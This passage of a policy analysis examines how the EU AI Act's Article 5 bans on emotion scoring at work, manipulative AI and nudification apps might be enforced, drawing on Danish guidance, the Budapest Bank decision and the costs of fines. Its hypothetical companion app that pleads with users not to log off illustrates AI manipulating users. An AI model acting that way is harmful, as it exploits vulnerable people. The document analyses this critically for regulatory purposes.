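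These counts are only a rough guide to who can enforce the bans. Denmark had no entry on the Commission's list, yet it was one of the first countries to prepare. A Danish law in force since August 2025 covers only the enforcement of the Act's Article 5, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, supervises both the emotion recognition ban and the manipulation bans, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. A year later, Denmark still had no supervisor for the transparency rules that had just taken effect, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports.

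The Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). They covered telemarketing, among other industries, which is a sensible place to look for software that scores agents' voices. Elsewhere, attention has gone to other parts of the Act. In October, the Act faced what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called its first test, which concerned lab incidents rather than call centres or companion apps.

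Since August, the AI Office, the European Data Protection Supervisor and national authorities have shared enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles the EU's own institutions, and national authorities handle everything else. A case about a leading chatbot manipulating its users would therefore go to the AI Office. Nearly every case about emotion scoring at work would go to a national authority, as would a case about a companion app built on another company's model.

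Neither the EU nor the national authorities have much enforcement capacity. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The AI Office also has to check the most powerful models for risks such as cyberattacks. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities.

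Authorities will rely heavily on complaints, but employees often know too little to make one. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3% of the people surveyed in British telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. Workers described unexplained drops in their scores and could not see the criteria. Union representatives said the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%.

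Britain has no equivalent of the emotion ban, so the survey shows how common such scoring can be in a country just outside the EU. Some of the tools may analyse only words, which the Commission's reading of the ban also allows. An agent in Copenhagen looking at the same dashboard could hardly tell whether the software had scored their words or, illegally, their voice.

### The Budapest Bank decision

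The closest enforcement precedent predates the AI Act. Budapest Bank used software to pick out keywords in recorded customer service calls and judge the speakers' emotions. The bank used the results to decide which unhappy customers to call back and to check the quality of its agents' work. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that this breached several of the GDPR's main principles. The bank had not properly told callers about the analysis or given them a real chance to object, and it had not shown that its interests outweighed theirs. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and fined it 250 million forints, roughly €700,000.

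The authority also wanted the bank to weigh its employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that the reasoning behind the emotion recognition ban is similar.

The decision went further than the AI Act's ban in one respect, because the authority treated the data drawn from voices as ordinary personal data, without relying on the GDPR's special rules for biometric data. A privacy regulator could therefore apply the same reasoning to transcripts, which the Commission excludes from the ban.

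The GDPR, though, leaves an employer more room to argue than the emotion ban does. Under the GDPR, a bank that informed everyone, weighed the interests carefully and kept records might persuade a regulator to accept some emotional analysis. The emotion ban prohibits scoring an agent's voice for anger even if the bank takes all these steps, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related.

### What an authority would have to prove

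A case under the emotion ban could be short. According to *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page summary from the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the main question is whether someone uses AI at work or in education to infer feelings from biometric data. National authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data and source code. An inspector could open a call centre's dashboard, find an "anger" score beside an agent's name, and confirm from the documentation that the score comes from the agent's voice. The case would not depend on whether the score was accurate, the employer acted on it or the agent was harmed.

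The employer could still argue, for instance, that the software reads only transcripts or that the scores were used only for training. An authority can settle most of these disputes by examining the product and the employer's records.

The manipulation bans require much more proof. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's guidance on Article 5(1)(a), *Vejledning om forbud mod AI der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, divides the ban into six conditions, from the technique to the significant harm, and a case fails if any one of them is not met.

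A companion app might respond to users who try to log off by telling them it will be lonely. The authority could establish the technique from conversation logs, but to show distortion it would also need to show what users would have done without the plea. The best evidence would probably be the company's own experiments, since app developers often show different messages to randomly chosen users and compare the results. If users who saw the plea stayed 20 minutes longer than those who didn't, the authority would have strong evidence of distortion. Without an experiment, it might have to compare the app's users with other people, which would be weaker evidence because lonely people are more likely to choose the app in the first place.

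Harm is even harder to prove, because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose the app has 50,000 Danish users, of whom 15 would go to hospital with a mental-health crisis in an ordinary year. If the app raised that number by a third, there would be 20. But chance alone would produce 20 or more about one year in eight, so a count of 20 would be weak evidence that the app caused harm.

The law makes this somewhat easier, since an authority does not have to prove that the distortion or the harm has already happened. A strong case might so rest on design documents, internal experiments and a few well-documented victims. The company would reply that the victims were already ill, that it had taken precautions, and that any influence was open and lawful.

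The Commission had a related difficulty in its review, which examined a database of 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. The database drew mostly on press coverage, and its summaries were often too brief to classify. The Commission believes the most harmful therapy chatbots and addictive designs may already break the manipulation bans. For AI companions more generally, it plans to watch the market and collect evidence.

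Regulators can often act against manipulative design under a law that is easier to apply, such as the Digital Services Act's rule on manipulative interfaces or consumer law on misleading sales practices. Even if they pursue such design vigorously, they may therefore rarely use the manipulation bans, and companies would then be changing their products because of other laws.

### What the risk of a fine adds

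European fines apply only to breaches of European law, so they give a company no direct reason to protect an employee in Ohio. They can still affect that employee, because a company with two versions of its software might mistakenly use the one with scores for an agent in Lyon. Removing the scores everywhere avoids that risk, so the risk is part of *D*, the yearly cost of keeping a second version.

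In the earlier call-centre example, dropping the scores abroad would cost the company €2 million a year (*L*), and a switch for European employees would cost €0.1 million. If selling the scores abroad carries no reputational or legal cost (*R*), the company would stop selling them there only if the expected cost of a mistake exceeded €1.9 million a year.

| Fine for a mistake | Yearly chance of the fine at which the company drops the scores abroad |
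|---|---|
| €35 million, the most Article 5 allows for a company of this size | More than 5.4% |
| €7 million | More than 27% |
| €0.7 million, about what Budapest Bank paid | Never, even if the fine were certain every year |

An authority would be unlikely to impose the maximum fine of 7% of turnover for an accidental slip, and with so few inspections the chance of any fine looks small. The maximum is therefore a poor guide to whether a vendor will keep selling emotion scores abroad. This fits the evidence from privacy law, where Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no sign that fear of European penalties led companies to improve their American policies.

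Enforcement matters more to vendors that do not yet comply in Europe. A few well-publicised cases would push them to build the switch or stop selling the scores to employers there. Such cases could also alarm multinational customers, as the prospect of the Act alarmed MorphCast's, and so raise *R*.

### The Digital Omnibus and the nudification ban

Legislators could have weakened Article 5 through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, but they left the emotion ban and the manipulation bans unchanged and added new bans. They did delay the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for uses such as employment and education and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", moved machinery to a separate regime and extended small companies' concessions to somewhat larger ones, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act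 News* (2026).

The ban on "nudification", or making intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, also covers video and audio. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider breaks the ban by selling a system for this purpose or by selling a general image generator without reasonable safety measures to prevent such use.

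An authority should find this ban much easier to enforce than the manipulation bans.

| | Emotion ban | Manipulation bans | Nudification ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must the authority show changed behaviour?** | No | Yes, or that the system is capable of it | No |
| **Must it show significant harm?** | No | Yes, or that it is reasonably likely | No |
| **Most useful evidence** | The dashboard and technical documentation | Conversation logs, internal experiments, victims' records | Tests of what the system will generate |
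| **Likely defence** | The data are not biometric, or the purpose is medical or safety | The influence was lawful, or the harm had another cause | The person consented, or safeguards were reasonable |

On 2 December 2026, the day the ban on nudification apps began to apply, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission had already used other digital laws to deal with generative AI, including in a formal investigation it opened in January 2026.

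The announcement gives the maximum fine but mentions no company that has paid a fine under any part of Article 5. According to the announcement, people can also enforce the new ban directly in court, and the same should be true of the older bans in Article 5. If so, a trade union could challenge an employer's emotion scoring without waiting for a regulator.

The nudification ban may spread more easily than the emotion ban. A company that makes a general image generator has little to gain from letting Americans create fake nude images of their classmates, and a safeguard in the model would protect people everywhere. The ban is less likely to affect specialist apps outside Europe, because their developers can leave the European market and app stores can remove the apps in Europe alone.

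### Pressure from Washington

The United States has put heavy pressure on European digital rules, but mostly on laws other than these bans. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, services laws or market rules affected American technology companies. That month the EU and the United States also promised, in a joint trade statement, to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. It also barred four European campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

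The AI Act has also met opposition. A June 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times said the White House had framed AI regulation as a threat to American technological leadership. It also said the wider backlash had led some American companies to challenge Brussels in court and others to redesign only their European services.

The ban on emotion scoring at work is unlikely to cause a trade dispute, because the largest American companies earn little from the practice and the vendors that depend on it are small. The manipulation bans are more likely to cause one. If the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, used them against a leading American chatbot, the Commission would be acting against a company the US government cares about while also conducting the EU's trade negotiations. A national authority that fined a call centre for emotion scoring would not face that conflict.

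American pressure also affects what companies do voluntarily outside Europe. A chatbot company that announced it was applying European manipulation rules to Americans might attract the kind of congressional attention that TikTok's content guidelines did. It could instead make the same change quietly and call it a safety improvement, which would make any European influence even harder to detect.

### Two readings of Europe's retreat

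On one reading, Europe is backing down. It has delayed the Act's largest set of duties, and Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026) reported that it did so after pressure. The Commission has also dropped its promised ban on exporting dangerous pesticides. In its review of Article 5, it declined for now to extend the emotion ban to areas such as migration. It said it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules, which will not apply until December 2027, would be inadequate there.

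Europe may instead be cutting paperwork while keeping its bans. Most member states in the Commission's review saw no need to change the list of bans, and most of the 547 organisations and individuals who answered its consultation did not ask for any ban to be removed. Companies were the largest group among the organisations. The consultation result is weaker evidence of support than it sounds, because the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. But the legislature lengthened Article 5 in the Omnibus, when it could have trimmed the article to please industry.

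The second reading fits the legislation better, but its weakness is that the delay also affects the bans. The emotion ban doesn't cover software that scores employees from transcripts, though such software generally counts as high-risk when employers use it to evaluate staff. Vendors can now sell it in Europe until December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements, so this legal substitute for voice scoring has become cheaper. A ban may also give employees no protection if authorities rarely enforce it.

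How long a company expects the EU to enforce the bans affects what it builds. Suppose a chatbot company can retrain its model to remove a manipulative behavior for a one-time cost of €6 million, or filter the model's answers to Europeans for €2 million a year, and would lose no income either way. If it expects the EU to enforce the manipulation bans for more than three years, retraining is cheaper, and users everywhere get the retrained model. If it expects the EU to give way after two years, the filter costs only €4 million, and users outside Europe keep the unfiltered model.

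The two readings lead to more similar results for a vendor of emotion scores, because neither gives it much reason to stop selling them in Ohio. If it thinks Europe is retreating, it may leave the scores on in Europe or turn them off in a way it can easily reverse. If it thinks the emotion ban will last, it will build a reliable switch to turn them off for European employees.

Foreign governments are also following how Europe enforces the bans. The Danish inspections are a start, but a legislator in Brasília would find very little evidence of whether the emotion ban protects employees or how a court would interpret "significant harm". Until European authorities publish decisions, other countries that copy the bans will have little more than the wording to learn from.
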